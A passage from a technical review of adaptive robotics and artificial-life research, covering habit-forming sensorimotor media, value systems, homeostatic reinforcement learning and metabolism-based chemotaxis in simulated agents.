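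A complete account must also explain spontaneous errors, in which the infant reaches to B although the experimenter has drawn attention only to A. Dineva and Schöner (2018), in *How infants' reaches reveal principles of sensorimotor decision making*, distinguish these from the errors that follow a switch from A to B. A trace of past reaches to A explains why an infant goes back to A, but does not by itself explain why an infant would leave A for B without prompting.

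### A preference for food that turns poisonous

Neither light helped or harmed the preference robot. *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems* (Barandiaran, 2004) gave a simulated robot a choice that affected an essential variable, its energy. The robot starts with 100 units of energy and loses one in each unit of time. Two sources of food, A and B, lie 20 to 27 units away. One adds five units of energy per unit of time, and the other is poisonous and removes five. The robot can smell both sources from a distance, but it can taste whether food is good only when it is close enough to eat it.

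The fitness function rewarded a high level of energy over the robot's life and did not include a term for approaching or avoiding anything. The taste signal was 1 for good food and −1 for poison, but these numbers had no built-in meaning for the network, which had to evolve a use for them. Neurons outside their homeostatic regions also drained a little of the robot's energy. Barandiaran found this drain hard to set. When it was high, the robots stood still, which kept their neurons stable, but the robots starved. When it was low, the neurons did not become homeostatic at all.

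In Barandiaran's first experiment, the good food stayed the same throughout a robot's life but varied from one life to the next. The plastic connections started at zero. The robot he analysed always tried food A first. If A was good, it kept returning there, and if A was poisonous, it switched to B, though less reliably. Its connections developed the same way in both cases until it first tasted A, after about 300 time steps, and then settled into one of two arrangements. When Barandiaran cut the taste signal to one of the motor neurons, the robot could no longer adapt in either case. In his account, this neuron worked as a value system that had evolved without a designer specifying it.

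Barandiaran then took the connections that had developed in a world where A was good and put them into a robot in a world where A was poisonous. The smell of A kept drawing the robot in, and the taste made it back away immediately, until the food was gone. The taste could no longer change the robot's preference. Barandiaran blames the plasticity rules, which, like Di Paolo's, tended to push connections to the ends of their range. In long tests, the robot's good behaviour also broke down after about 15,000 time steps.

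In a second experiment, the good food and the poison swapped roles partway through each robot's life. The best robot coped with any number of these swaps, but it did equally well with its connections frozen, so its success did not depend on plasticity. It circled between the two sources. Poison had little effect on its network, so the robot passed through and continued to the other source. Good food made it move rapidly back and forth, which kept it there until the food ran out.

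The robot in the second experiment had no lasting preference and dealt with a changing world much better than the robot that had one. A preference spares a robot from sampling both foods every time, but this helps only while the world stays as it was when the preference formed. Barandiaran had difficulty setting the distances and energy use so that evolution would favour learning over this kind of sampling. Many of his evolutionary runs produced robots whose plasticity played no significant part.

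### Habits that wear their own path

Researchers chose the homeostatic regions of all these robots in advance. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) used no such regions in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*. They compared a habit to a trail across a meadow. Walkers wear down the grass, which makes the trail easier to follow, so more walkers use it. If they stop coming, the grass grows back. A *habit* in this sense is a pattern of behaviour that sustains the inner structure that produces it.

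An *iterant deformable sensorimotor medium* takes the place of the grass. It works in a space with one dimension for each sensor and motor, scaled from 0 to 1. A robot with two light sensors and two wheel motors has a four-dimensional space, and its sensor and motor values at any moment define a single point in it. As the robot moves, the medium stores records called *nodes*. Each node holds a point the robot passed through, the direction and speed at which its sensor and motor values were changing there, and a weight that starts at zero. The medium adds a node only where existing ones are sparse or weak.

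When the robot comes near a node's point again, the node pushes the motors to change as they were changing when the medium stored it, so the robot repeats the old movement. The node also pulls the motors towards the settings recorded there, which brings the robot back if it has strayed. The medium averages these influences over all the nodes, with close and heavily weighted nodes counting more. It controls only the motors, because what the sensors register next depends on the body and the surroundings.

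A node's closeness, *d*, is 1 when the robot is exactly at its point and falls off steeply with distance. At a distance of 0.05 it is about 0.15, and at 0.1 it is practically zero. The weight *w* then changes according to

dw/dt = −1 + 10d.

A node that the robot never revisits loses one unit of weight per unit of time, and after 1,000 units of time it has about 15 per cent of its original influence. While the robot is at the node's point, the weight grows by nine units per unit of time. A node therefore keeps its weight if the robot spends a tenth of its time there and the rest far away. Because the medium averages the nodes' influences, fading matters only relative to other nodes. If all the nodes in an area fade together, they still steer the robot, and the medium starts to store new nodes that record the same movements. A habit can therefore outlast the nodes that began it, provided the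 robot keeps performing it.

Egbert and Barandiaran first used a robot on a line with one motor and one light sensor. An outside controller moved it back and forth on one side of a lamp for 20 time units, then handed control to the medium. The robot kept moving back and forth at about the same speed and over about the same distance. When they put it back at its starting point, it soon returned to the same movement.

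Egbert and Barandiaran then trained a two-wheeled robot for 100 units of time with controllers modelled on Braitenberg's vehicles. One controller drove the robot straight to the lamp, another made it weave from side to side on the way, and a third turned it away from the lamp. Afterwards the medium reproduced all three behaviours, even though the researchers moved the robot to a random place every 50 units. The behaviour lasted longer than the original nodes could have stayed effective without being revisited, so the robot's own movements must have been maintaining it.

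The last experiment involved no training. The researchers filled the medium with 5,000 nodes from random walks through the four-dimensional space, released the robot from many starting points and observed its behaviour towards the end of each trial. They sorted the paths by eye into five groups. In one, the robot drove round the lamp in a square with rounded corners. All five kept this robot within a certain range of distances from the lamp, while other random sets of nodes produced robots with habits that kept them away from it. Some habits lasted indefinitely and others led into new ones. One robot turned in tight circles that drifted towards the lamp, until the light became bright enough for other nodes to influence its movement.

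No reward or target specified which movements these robots should keep. Their designers still chose how fast the nodes fade, how far each node's influence reaches and what body the robot has, all of which affect which habits can form. The medium also cannot learn some behaviours. For example, it would fail to reproduce a pattern of small movements for ten seconds followed by large ones for ten seconds, because nothing in the robot's sensors or motors indicates when to switch. Grouping paths by eye is also a weak basis for counting a robot's habits.

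### From single habits to networks of habits

Most of the robot's habits just repeat, without supporting or interrupting one another as a person's habits do. Critics have objected that such models are too simple to explain intelligent behaviour, and that a robot would need to develop an increasingly complex network of habits. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) describes a controller meant to address this criticism. It has many small units, each similar to Egbert and Barandiaran's medium, and only one of them controls the motors at a time.

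The units work together like the actions in bouncing a basketball. A player pushes the ball down, prepares for its return, and receives it, which puts the player in position to push again. Each action has to end in a condition from which the next can start. The controller stores movements that led from a unit's starting conditions to its final ones. It strengthens those that support the network as a whole and weakens those that disrupt it. A robot with this controller learned to tell objects apart, a standard task for simple simulated agents, through a mixture of random movement and repetition.

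The robot had no separate reward signal, but its designers supplied the structure of the network that its movements had to support. They set a standard by hand for the order of the robot's actions, rather than for its neurons' firing rates. The robot can do more than the 2014 medium, but less of its organisation comes from its own history.

*Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition* (2025) develops the idea of a habit further, using the example of a person catching a ball. Moving to the left always shifts the ball's image to the right, a fact about bodies and space that holds whether or not anyone uses it. The catcher's habit is the whole sequence of movements that uses this fact to catch the ball. A lifetime of such habits makes up the agent's *sensorimotor habitat*, the part of its possible world that it actually lives in. The robot that avoids the lamp has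 a small habitat because it never gets close enough to experience bright light, so it cannot form any habit that depends on it.

In *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems*, Aguilera also looks for autonomy in how an agent's behaviour is organised rather than in how its body produces its own material. If autonomy can be found there, a robot could have something of its own to maintain without a metabolism, though it remains open whether maintaining a habit is enough to give a robot values.

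### When a habit works against survival

The medium's equations contain no term for the robot's survival. Suppose the robot that Egbert and Barandiaran trained to avoid light ran on Di Paolo's battery. Every time it turned away from a lamp, it would strengthen the nodes that made it turn away, and its charge would fall further. The habit would continue until the battery was flat, and then end, because a habit needs a working robot to perform it. Egbert and Barandiaran therefore describe the robot as the habit's host, which a habit can benefit or harm.

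Barandiaran's robot shows the same conflict in a neural controller, since the preference that once led it to food later led it back to poison. Animals can behave similarly. Egbert and Barandiaran mention rats that have learned routes to several water sources. When such a rat is short of salt, it may still take its most familiar route rather than the one to the saltiest water. In people, the conflict is often between a habit and an intention. James and Froese (2025), in *4E Cognition and the Intention-Action Gap*, discuss why people fail to do what they intend, and treat habits, identities and the stories people tell about themselves as forms of organisation on different scales. On this view, changing a habit involves more than deciding to stop.

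A habit that harms the robot is a problem for anyone who wants to build useful robots this way, but it is also evidence that the habit is partly independent of the robot's survival. If every habit served the robot's energy supply, an observer could explain all of its behaviour by its need for energy. That need can't explain a habit that persists even though it reduces the supply. In these models, such a habit persists because performing it maintains the structure that produces it. But a river also maintains its own course by deepening its bed, so independence from survival is not enough to make a pattern of behaviour a goal.

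Egbert and Cañamero's *Habit-Based Regulation of Essential Variables* (2014) brought Ashby's essential variables into this line of work. Egbert and Barandiaran describe the wider project as a study of how healthy and unhealthy habits form, with diabetes management as a practical case. One of its questions was how to bias a robot towards habits that keep its blood sugar within a healthy range. The researchers chose not to use explicit rewards and punishments at that stage.

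A simple way to apply Ashby's principle would be to make nodes fade faster while an essential variable is out of bounds. A habit that let blood sugar fall too low would then weaken, and the robot would drift into other movements until one of them raised the level again. The speed of fading would be critical. At the rate Egbert and Barandiaran used, an abandoned node takes 1,000 units of time to lose most of its influence, and the robot keeps revisiting the nodes of a harmful habit. Those nodes would have to lose more weight than each repetition restores, and lose it before the robot ran out of sugar. If nodes faded too readily, a brief shortage would wipe out good habits along with the bad one.

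## Turning inner needs into a learning signal

A reward could bias a robot towards habits that keep its blood sugar up, but a designer ordinarily decides which events are rewarded. Many researchers have instead tried to compute the reward inside the robot. Some add a separate value system that scores events. Others derive the reward from the state of the robot's body, so that food brings a large reward when the robot is hungry and none when it is full.

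### Value systems and the designer's score

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and his colleagues argued that a brain develops by a kind of natural selection among its connections. An infant learning to reach makes many movements. When one of them brings the hand close to its target, a value system becomes active and strengthens the connections that took part. Evolution supplies the value system before birth, and learning does not change its criterion. The value system is more flexible than a built-in program for reaching, because its criterion works for both short and long arms.

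Edelman's group tried the idea in a robot that learned by conditioning in the real world. In the textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued that any autonomous robot needs such a value system to judge what is good for it. They also noted that a very specific value system leaves the robot little flexibility, while a very general one hardly constrains what it learns.

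Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, objected that a value system is a small piece of the old, disembodied artificial intelligence inside a robot that is supposed to do without it. The designer still has to decide in advance that a hand near its target is good, and has only moved the scoring inside the robot. The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska had asked in 1997 whether value systems were a "vestigial ghost in the machine". Value systems depend on particular sensory channels working properly, and can score only the situations that somebody foresaw. Defenders can answer that animals got their criteria from evolution. That may be so, but it doesn't explain how an animal comes to value something its ancestors never met.

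### A value signal that lost its meaning

Rohde and Di Paolo tested whether a value signal can be separated from the behaviour it scores. They evolved controllers for a two-wheeled robot that had to approach lamps while producing a signal that rose as it got closer. Its two sensors registered only whether a lamp was in view, not how bright it was, so the robot had no direct measure of distance. A controller's fitness was essentially its score for approaching lamps multiplied by its score for estimating distance, so it had to do both.

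The robot they analysed had a very simple network, with no feedback connections. Its estimate was about 0.8 when only the left sensor detected the lamp, 0.5 when both did, and close to zero when only the right one did or neither did. The estimate followed the true distance closely because of how the robot moved, even though the rule itself looks absurd. The robot turned right until its left sensor found the lamp, then approached with the lamp slipping in and out of the right sensor's view. During the approach, the periods when both sensors detected the lamp grew shorter, so the average estimate rose gradually. The robot then circled the lamp anticlockwise at its closest distance, with only the left sensor detecting it.

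Rohde and Di Paolo then let the signal guide learning. They kept the estimating part of the network fixed and evolved the three connections from sensors to motors again, this time selecting only for a high estimate. This stood in for the selection that Edelman thought happens within a lifetime. The robot's phototaxis soon got worse, although the connections had changed only slightly, and after 50 generations the robot avoided the lamp. A robot can keep a lamp on its left at any distance, so it could raise the estimate without getting closer. Rohde and Di Paolo call this *semantic drift*.

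In further runs, the researchers let the estimating neuron send signals back into the network. Some of the evolved robots could not find lamps without this neuron, but only because it passed on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, which helped the robot turn left. A neuroscientist who recorded from the neuron would see its activity rise with success and might well conclude that it was a value system.

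They concluded that a value system can guide learning only if a designer isolates it and fixes its meaning, and that such a system cannot produce new values. The experiment is good evidence that a signal can track success and still be unsuitable for guiding learning. However, this signal tracked distance only because of a peculiarity in how the robot moved. In Di Paolo's battery robot, the charge depends on light however the robot moves, so learning that raised the charge could not end up making the robot avoid light altogether.

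### Reward as a fall in drive

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that events are rewarding when they reduce a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a mathematical theory. An agent has several inner levels *hᵢ*, such as glucose and temperature, and each has a preferred level or *set point*, *hᵢ**. The agent's *drive* measures how far all the levels together are from their set points:

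D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

H stands for the whole list of levels, and the exponents *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive grows. If an event changes the levels by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Any standard reinforcement learning method can then use *r* as its reward.

If an agent regulates only its food level, with a set point of 10, *n* = 4 and *m* = 3, its drive is its distance from the set point, raised to the power 4/3. At level 4, the drive is 10.90. Two units of food reduce it to 6.35, so they are worth about 4.5. At level 8, the same amount of food reduces the drive from 2.52 to zero and is worth about 2.5. At level 10, it pushes the agent past its set point and is worth about minus 2.5. These values follow from the agent's food level and from the set point and exponents, which someone chose without assigning a value to food directly.

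If both exponents are 2, drive is ordinary distance, and two units of food are worth 2 at both level 4 and level 8. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that *n* is greater than *m* and *m* is greater than 1. This assumption also makes the agent avoid risk. At level 4, two units for certain are worth 4.55, while an even chance of four units or nothing is worth 4.19 on average.

The same assumption makes drives compete. Suppose the agent also needs water, again with a set point of 10. When its food level is 8 and it has enough water, two units of food are worth 2.52. If its water level falls to 4, they are worth only 0.04, although they still raise its food level by the same amount. Animals show similar effects, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reducing the appetite for phosphorus.

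### When seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that under certain conditions, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the inner levels closest to their set points. The proof depends on discounting. In reinforcement learning, a reward *t* steps in the future usually counts for only γᵗ of its full value, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. When one adds up the discounted falls in drive along a course of behaviour, each intermediate drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and slightly less weight. What remains is

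Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁.

The starting drive D₀ is the same whatever the agent does. The most reward therefore goes with the smallest discounted sum of drives.

For example, an agent with a drive of 10 might reach its set point in two steps, passing through a drive of either 5 or 20. If γ is 0.9, the first route is worth 9.5 and the second 8. Without discounting, both are worth 10 because a later recovery cancels out any deviation, so the agent has no reason to avoid a detour that might kill it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

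The proof covers only behaviour that ends at the set point, so it does not cover an agent that dies. This makes the exact definition of reward important. Suppose the reward at every step were minus the drive. With a γ of 0.99, an agent stuck at a drive of 0.5 would expect a discounted total of −50, whereas one that died immediately at a drive of 1 would get only −1, so the agent would learn to die. If the reward is instead the fall in drive, an agent that starts at its set point loses 0.5 by living on at a drive of 0.5 and about 1 by dying, so dying is worse. Yoshida and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier work and found that the fall in drive performed best.

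Even where the proof holds, it concerns total deviation, not Ashby's limits. A short, extreme deviation can add up to the same total as a long, mild one, though only the extreme one may be fatal. Keramati and Gutkin tried to show that a learner need not visit lethal states to discover that they are bad. They started 100,000 simulated agents 30 units from the set point with no knowledge of which actions helped. Over 1,500 trials, the agents converged on the set point, and none strayed further than 61 units from it. All of them would have survived if the lethal limit were 100 units, but at least one would have died if it were 60. The agents could also reverse any step, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff cannot.

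The agent also needs an estimate of what each outcome will do to its body that is right on average. Digestion is too slow for an animal to learn from it which bite helped, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste and smell supply the estimate. This would explain why food injected into a vein is not rewarding, although it reduces the need.

### Regulating ahead of need

Di Paolo's battery robot changes its behaviour only after its charge has gone out of bounds. Animals often act sooner. In *allostasis*, an animal regulates its body in anticipation of a need, as when it shivers at a signal that cold is coming.

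In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

A thermostat cannot warm up in advance like this, because the temperature is still correct when the cue appears. Classical drive theory could not explain the response either, since warming up at that point increases the drive. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned it because reinforcement learning adds up later consequences. Warming up slightly reduces reward at first but prevents a greater loss when the alcohol takes effect. The set point does not have to move, whereas some theories of allostasis explain anticipation by a shift in it.

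*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) extends this reasoning to needs that affect one another. A fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system recover from an infection, so it can reduce the total deviation across needs. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) adapts the theory to continuous time and describes an agent whose body drifts out of balance unless the agent keeps acting.

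### Choosing between needs

An agent with several needs has to decide which to serve first. It can combine them in one drive, or it can have a separate learner for each need, as in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023). There, the learners compete to choose the next action. In a range of simulated environments, this satisfied the agent's needs better than a single learner that handled them all.

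*Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (2022) describes an agent that chooses between competing needs without learning from reward. Two groups of simulated neurons, one for each need, inhibit each other, so the stronger need suppresses the weaker one and the agent does not waver halfway between two resources. In one study, the agent needed water and warmth, and the warm area shrank during the simulation. Over 50 runs, the agent's path followed the changing warm area. Strong inhibition can also keep a need dominant after the agent has satisfied it, but a burst of inhibition to both groups when the need was satisfied made switching easier.

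Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, worked with a small humanoid robot, a Nao, that had to find red balls for food and green balls for drink. Each deficit grew by 0.1 every quarter of a second, and the robot "died" when either reached 100. From deficits of 20, it had three minutes and twenty seconds to find both. A bite or a sip reduced the matching deficit by 10, which bought 25 seconds. The strength of each motivation was

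deficit × (1 + α × cue),

where the cue is the apparent size of the nearest suitable ball. With a hunger of 30 and a thirst of 40, the robot normally looks for drink. If it sees only food, it goes for the food when α times the cue is more than a third.

A simulated pleasure hormone raised α when the robot's situation improved, which made the robot more likely to continue with whatever it had found. Pleasure alters this robot's perception, but the robot does not learn from it. Lewis and Cañamero found that pleasure could help the robot stay viable even when the hormone's release did not depend on satisfying a need.

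### Robots and simulated animals that learn from need

Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Value*, simulated an agent with three inner variables (nutrition, stamina and restlessness) and let it learn which behaviours to perform and in what order. The agent started from random inner states and had to bring itself back to a satisfied one. It would stop operating if it ran out of nutrition or stamina, but restlessness could not stop it. When the value of an outcome depended on the agent's inner state, the agent learned faster and behaved in more stable patterns. The behaviours themselves, such as eating and wandering, were programmed in advance.

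More recent agents also learn how to move. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, simulated a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints among red and blue balls of food. A large neural network set the force at each joint 20 times a second. The robot had two nutrient levels with set points of zero, and it died if either rose above 1 or fell below −1. Each level fell by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball raised the matching level by 0.1. One ball therefore lasted about 33 seconds. A robot that began at its set points and ate nothing would die in about five and a half minutes, whereas a full life lasted 50 minutes.

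The robot's reward was 100 times the fall in drive, minus small penalties for tilting its body and for effort. Its walking and foraging therefore came mostly from its needs, with some help from the penalties, which the researchers added to make training easier. The drive was the sum of the squared deviations (*n* = 2, *m* = 1). With these exponents, a lack of blue food does not reduce the value of red food, so the needs compete only because the robot cannot walk to two balls at once.

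Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues tested whether such a robot would eat like an animal over long periods. When every available food contains too much of one nutrient and too little of another, some species minimise their overall distance from the ideal diet, some accept an equal excess and shortage, and others regulate only one of the nutrients. The simulated robots reproduced all three patterns with the same reward but different metabolisms. The second pattern, for example, came from a metabolism in which a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other. Changing the weight of each nutrient in the drive also changed the long-term diet.

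These robots learned in a world whose rules did not change. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested an agent whose food was in one of three places and had a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step. The agent lost 0.05 units of energy per step and gained 0.12 when it ate, and choosing the right place produced food nine times out of ten. An agent that chose places at random would take in only 0.036 units per step on average and slowly starve.

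An agent that sensed only its energy level failed to survive for long unless the food happened to stay put. An agent that also sensed its own last action, and had a network with memory, learned to search again when the food moved. It did better still when it received its last four energy readings instead of one. An agent that received the reward directly as an input learned fastest. To be adaptable, an agent therefore has to be able to connect a change in its body with what it has just done, as well as compute reward from its needs.

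In all these simulations, a hungry agent is as capable as a full one until it dies. The four-legged robot's joints, for instance, work equally well at nutrient levels of −0.9 and zero. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines *vulnerability* as a circular relation in which an agent's inner state affects its ability to regulate that state, so that self-regulation gets harder as the agent's condition worsens. An earlier project by Yoshida and Man, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024), studied agents whose inner states depend on one another. A partner's hunger can then raise an agent's own drive, which makes feeding the partner rewarding.

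Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to build a vulnerable learner. Their network classifies images of handwritten digits, and the digits affect its learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example. Digits 5 to 9 raise the rate and digits 0 to 4 lower it. After every hundred images, the network can "ingest" the current digit or reject it. It tests both options on a copy of itself, using recent images and their labels, and chooses the option that makes the copy more accurate.

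Man and colleagues disrupted the task by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits. With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network continued to improve. The homeostatic network raised its learning rate quickly when swaps became frequent but hardly lowered it when they became rare again.

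They attribute the advantage to the network having something at stake. A simpler explanation is that any learner that regularly tries a different learning rate and keeps the better one should cope well with change, whether or not it depends on digits to make the adjustment. The experiment compared the network only with networks whose learning rates were constant or varied randomly. In the paper's pseudocode, the rate also changes according to the digit the network predicts, not the digit's true label. If the experiments ran this way, mistaking a 3 for an 8 could not cause the unexpected harm that would make the network vulnerable.

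### Learning from drive or regulating each neuron

Man and colleagues also criticised the earlier robots with homeostatic plasticity because their designers had picked arbitrary quantities and called them homeostatic. A drive at least measures something the agent consumes. Unlike a robot with self-regulating neurons, a robot that learns from drive cannot settle into stable failure, because its energy keeps falling and its drive keeps rising until it finds food.

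Drive also gives more guidance than the bound on the battery robot's charge, which only triggers random changes. A reward based on drive shows at every step whether the robot's internal state is improving, and a learner can trace the improvement back to earlier actions. This should speed recovery from a sensor inversion, as long as the robot is still learning. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues stopped their robot's learning after training, so its controller could not have rebuilt its connections if they had then swapped its sensors. Homeostatic plasticity remains available throughout a robot's life, but recovery through it is slow and unreliable.

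These experiments used such different bodies and tasks that we can't tell from their results which method is better. Both methods also needed a lot of preparation, which is easy to overlook. The drive-based agents died and restarted many times before they could keep themselves alive, and the homeostatic robots came from many generations of selection. A fair test would give both kinds of controller the same body, count all the training and selection each needed, and then introduce a disturbance that neither had encountered.

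Both methods depend on targets that a designer sets by hand. With plasticity, the designer sets the neurons' homeostatic regions and usually a fitness function. With drive, the designer chooses the set points, the exponents and the weight of each need, but does not have to specify how the robot should meet its needs. Designers can leave some of these choices to evolution. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues (2005) evolved the way agents value the effects of their behaviour. According to Cos and colleagues, only a small fraction of the agents were physiologically stable enough to pass their values on. Whether a robot can have values of its own when someone else set its targets is a separate question.

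Drive-based learning is most vulnerable to errors in its information about the body's state. If a charge sensor sticks at the set point, food stops being rewarding and the robot can starve without any sign of trouble. Errors in estimating outcomes are just as serious. Keramati and Gutkin modelled very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus, *T*, to its reward. Agents that began 50 units below their set point stopped eating when they reached it if the food was ordinary, but went past it if the food was tasty. If drive is the squared deviation from the set point and each bite adds K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With a bonus of 4 on a one-unit bite, for example, the agent regulates its food level as reliably as before, but around a level two units too high.

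## Making behaviour depend on a metabolism

A robot with a stuck charge sensor can run out of power next to its energy source, because the reading that guides its behaviour is separate from the charge that keeps it running. Behaviour and survival are harder to separate in a living cell. A cell's *metabolism*, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into energy and into more of the cell, keeps the cell alive, and in some bacteria it also affects how they swim. Researchers have tried to build artificial agents in which one process both sustains the agent and affects its behaviour, using simulated chemistry and physical machines.

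Researchers building computer models of autopoiesis, or self-production, had paid little attention to behaviour until Egbert and Di Paolo (2009), in *Integrating behavior and autopoiesis*, built a model to explore how the two are related. They found that a mechanism of behaviour could be related to the self-producing processes yet distinct from them, and that the network of processes could change over time while still sustaining itself. Steering by how well self-production was going had limits that a partly separate behavioural mechanism could avoid.

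Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues (2023), in *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms*, describe another model from 2009, a simulated disc that needs two foods, R₁ and R₂, found in different places. Three reactions keep it going:

X + R₁ → X + Y

Y + R₂ → Y + X

X + Y ↔ 2Z

X helps turn one food, R₁, into Y, and Y helps turn the other food, R₂, into X. X and Y combine to form Z, which the disc has to keep producing. All three chemicals break down by themselves, so the disc would die if it stayed with either food. It moves towards whichever side is making Z faster. Beside R₁ it gains Y but runs short of X, so Z soon forms faster on the side that gets more R₂, and the disc moves that way. Beside R₂ it runs short of Y and turns back. Lewis and Cañamero's humanoid robot needed a formula to weigh hunger against thirst, but the disc alternates between its needs without one.

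### A cell that stops where it can feed

Many bacteria, including *Escherichia coli*, swim by turning long filaments called flagella. The cell *runs* in a roughly straight line when the flagella turn one way, and *tumbles* on the spot when they turn the other way, which leaves it facing a random direction. By varying how often they tumble, bacteria can gather where a chemical is plentiful, which biologists call *chemotaxis*. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated cells whose tumbling depends only on their metabolism.

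They reduced metabolism to one overall reaction. If M is a raw material, E a source of energy, C a catalyst and W waste, then

M + E + C → 2C + W.

The catalyst binds one of the two resources, and the pair then reacts with the other, leaving two molecules of catalyst where there was one. M and E enter the cell from its surroundings, and the catalyst steadily breaks down. If one leaves out the intermediate step and the reverse reactions, the amount of catalyst changes at the rate

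dC/dt = (kME − d)C,

where *k* sets the speed of the reaction and *d* is the fraction of the catalyst that breaks down per unit of time. When ME is greater than d/k, the catalyst multiplies until it uses up the resources as fast as they arrive. When ME is smaller, the catalyst dwindles. If C ever reached zero, it would stay there however much food arrived, because only catalyst can make more catalyst. The flat battery in Di Paolo's robot, by contrast, recharges as soon as there is light.

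At each step of the simulation, a cell's chance of tumbling is proportional to C. If a starved cell has a 1 per cent chance, it runs for 99 steps on average between tumbles and wanders widely. If the chance rises to 50 per cent in a rich spot, the cell runs for only one step on average between tumbles and hardly gets anywhere. The cell wanders at random, with no information about where the food is, until it reaches a place where its metabolism runs well, and then stays there. This strategy is called *selective stopping*. *E. coli* normally uses a more sophisticated strategy, in which it compares a chemical's present concentration with its recent concentration and runs for longer while the concentration is rising.

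### New foods, poisons and mixtures

Egbert and colleagues spread 100 cells evenly over a square 200 units wide, and the cells gathered round a single source of M and E. In a second run, they added another pair of resources, which the cells could use through a duplicate set of reactions. This pair was available everywhere at half the peak concentration of the first. The cells no longer gathered at the source, because they were well enough fed to tumble wherever they were. The real bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* also stops responding to attractants when it has another food.

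In the next test, each pair of resources had its own corner, and cells gathered in both corners. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that made one of the resources useless inside the cell. The cells drifted away from the corner with that resource and continued to gather in the other.

A poison repelled cells even when food was evenly distributed. Near the poison, the cells' catalyst level fell, so they tumbled less and swam away. The cells do not detect the poison itself, so the same response would work against any poison that slowed the metabolism quickly enough, including one their ancestors had never encountered.

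In another experiment, cells could use a food only if they had already absorbed a second chemical, found only in a strip on the other side of the square. Cells that had wandered through the strip stopped at the food, while the others swam past it. Whether the food attracted a cell therefore depended on what the cell had absorbed earlier, although it had no memory apart from its chemistry.

Finally, the researchers made M increase along one side of the square and E along the other, and added a patch of poison. Over 50 runs, the 5,000 cells collected where the combination could sustain their metabolism, not where either resource was most plentiful. The resource that binds to the catalyst first mattered more, possibly because that step is slower and holds up the rest. Egbert and colleagues also imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. Their cell would stay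 in the mixture but move away from either chemical alone. A cell with a receptor for each chemical would need extra machinery to respond differently to the mixture.

These results are impressive for one reaction and one rule, but they depend less on self-production than the cell's design suggests. Egbert and colleagues point out that a cell that converted a resource into a product, without any catalyst making more of itself, would behave in much the same way. The experiments therefore support the idea of steering by an internal product that reflects the combined effect of the surroundings, but they don't show that this product must be part of a self-producing network.

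The researchers also chose the direction of the link between catalyst and tumbling. If more catalyst made the cell tumble less, the same metabolism would make well-fed cells swim away from their food and starving ones stay where they were. Swimming also uses no energy in the model. A cell with almost no catalyst swims continuously, whereas a real cell in that state would be running out of energy to turn its flagella. The model never removes a starved cell, and all 5,000 were still there at the end of the last experiment. The simulated cell takes in energy and material and produces its own catalyst, but its builders supplied its membrane, its flagella and the rule that connects them to the catalyst.

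### Metabolism compared with receptors

Biologists had mostly assumed that chemotaxis was *metabolism-independent*. On that view, membrane receptors detect particular chemicals and control the flagella regardless of the metabolism's current state. In *metabolism-dependent* chemotaxis, the metabolism influences this sensing machinery. The 2010 model is *metabolism-based*, meaning that the metabolism controls movement directly, without receptors.

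Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared the two extremes in a simulated cell that could raise or lower the amount of food around it. The cell starved if its metabolic product fell too low and burst if the product rose too high. Egbert added the upper limit because otherwise the best policy would always have been to eat as much as possible, though overfeeding may rarely or never kill real bacteria. He tuned each method of control to keep the cell alive from as many starting conditions as possible.

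The receptor-like control moved the food level towards 1.12, whatever the state of the metabolism. The simplest metabolism-based control raised the food level when the product was below 4 and lowered it when the product was above 4. Both killed a cell that started with plenty of food outside but very little product inside. Such a cell needs extra food for a short time to restart its growth. The receptor-like control immediately reduced the food to 1.12, and the cell starved. The metabolism-based control rightly increased the food, but kept increasing it until the product approached 4. By then there was too much food for the cell to slow its growth in time, and it burst.

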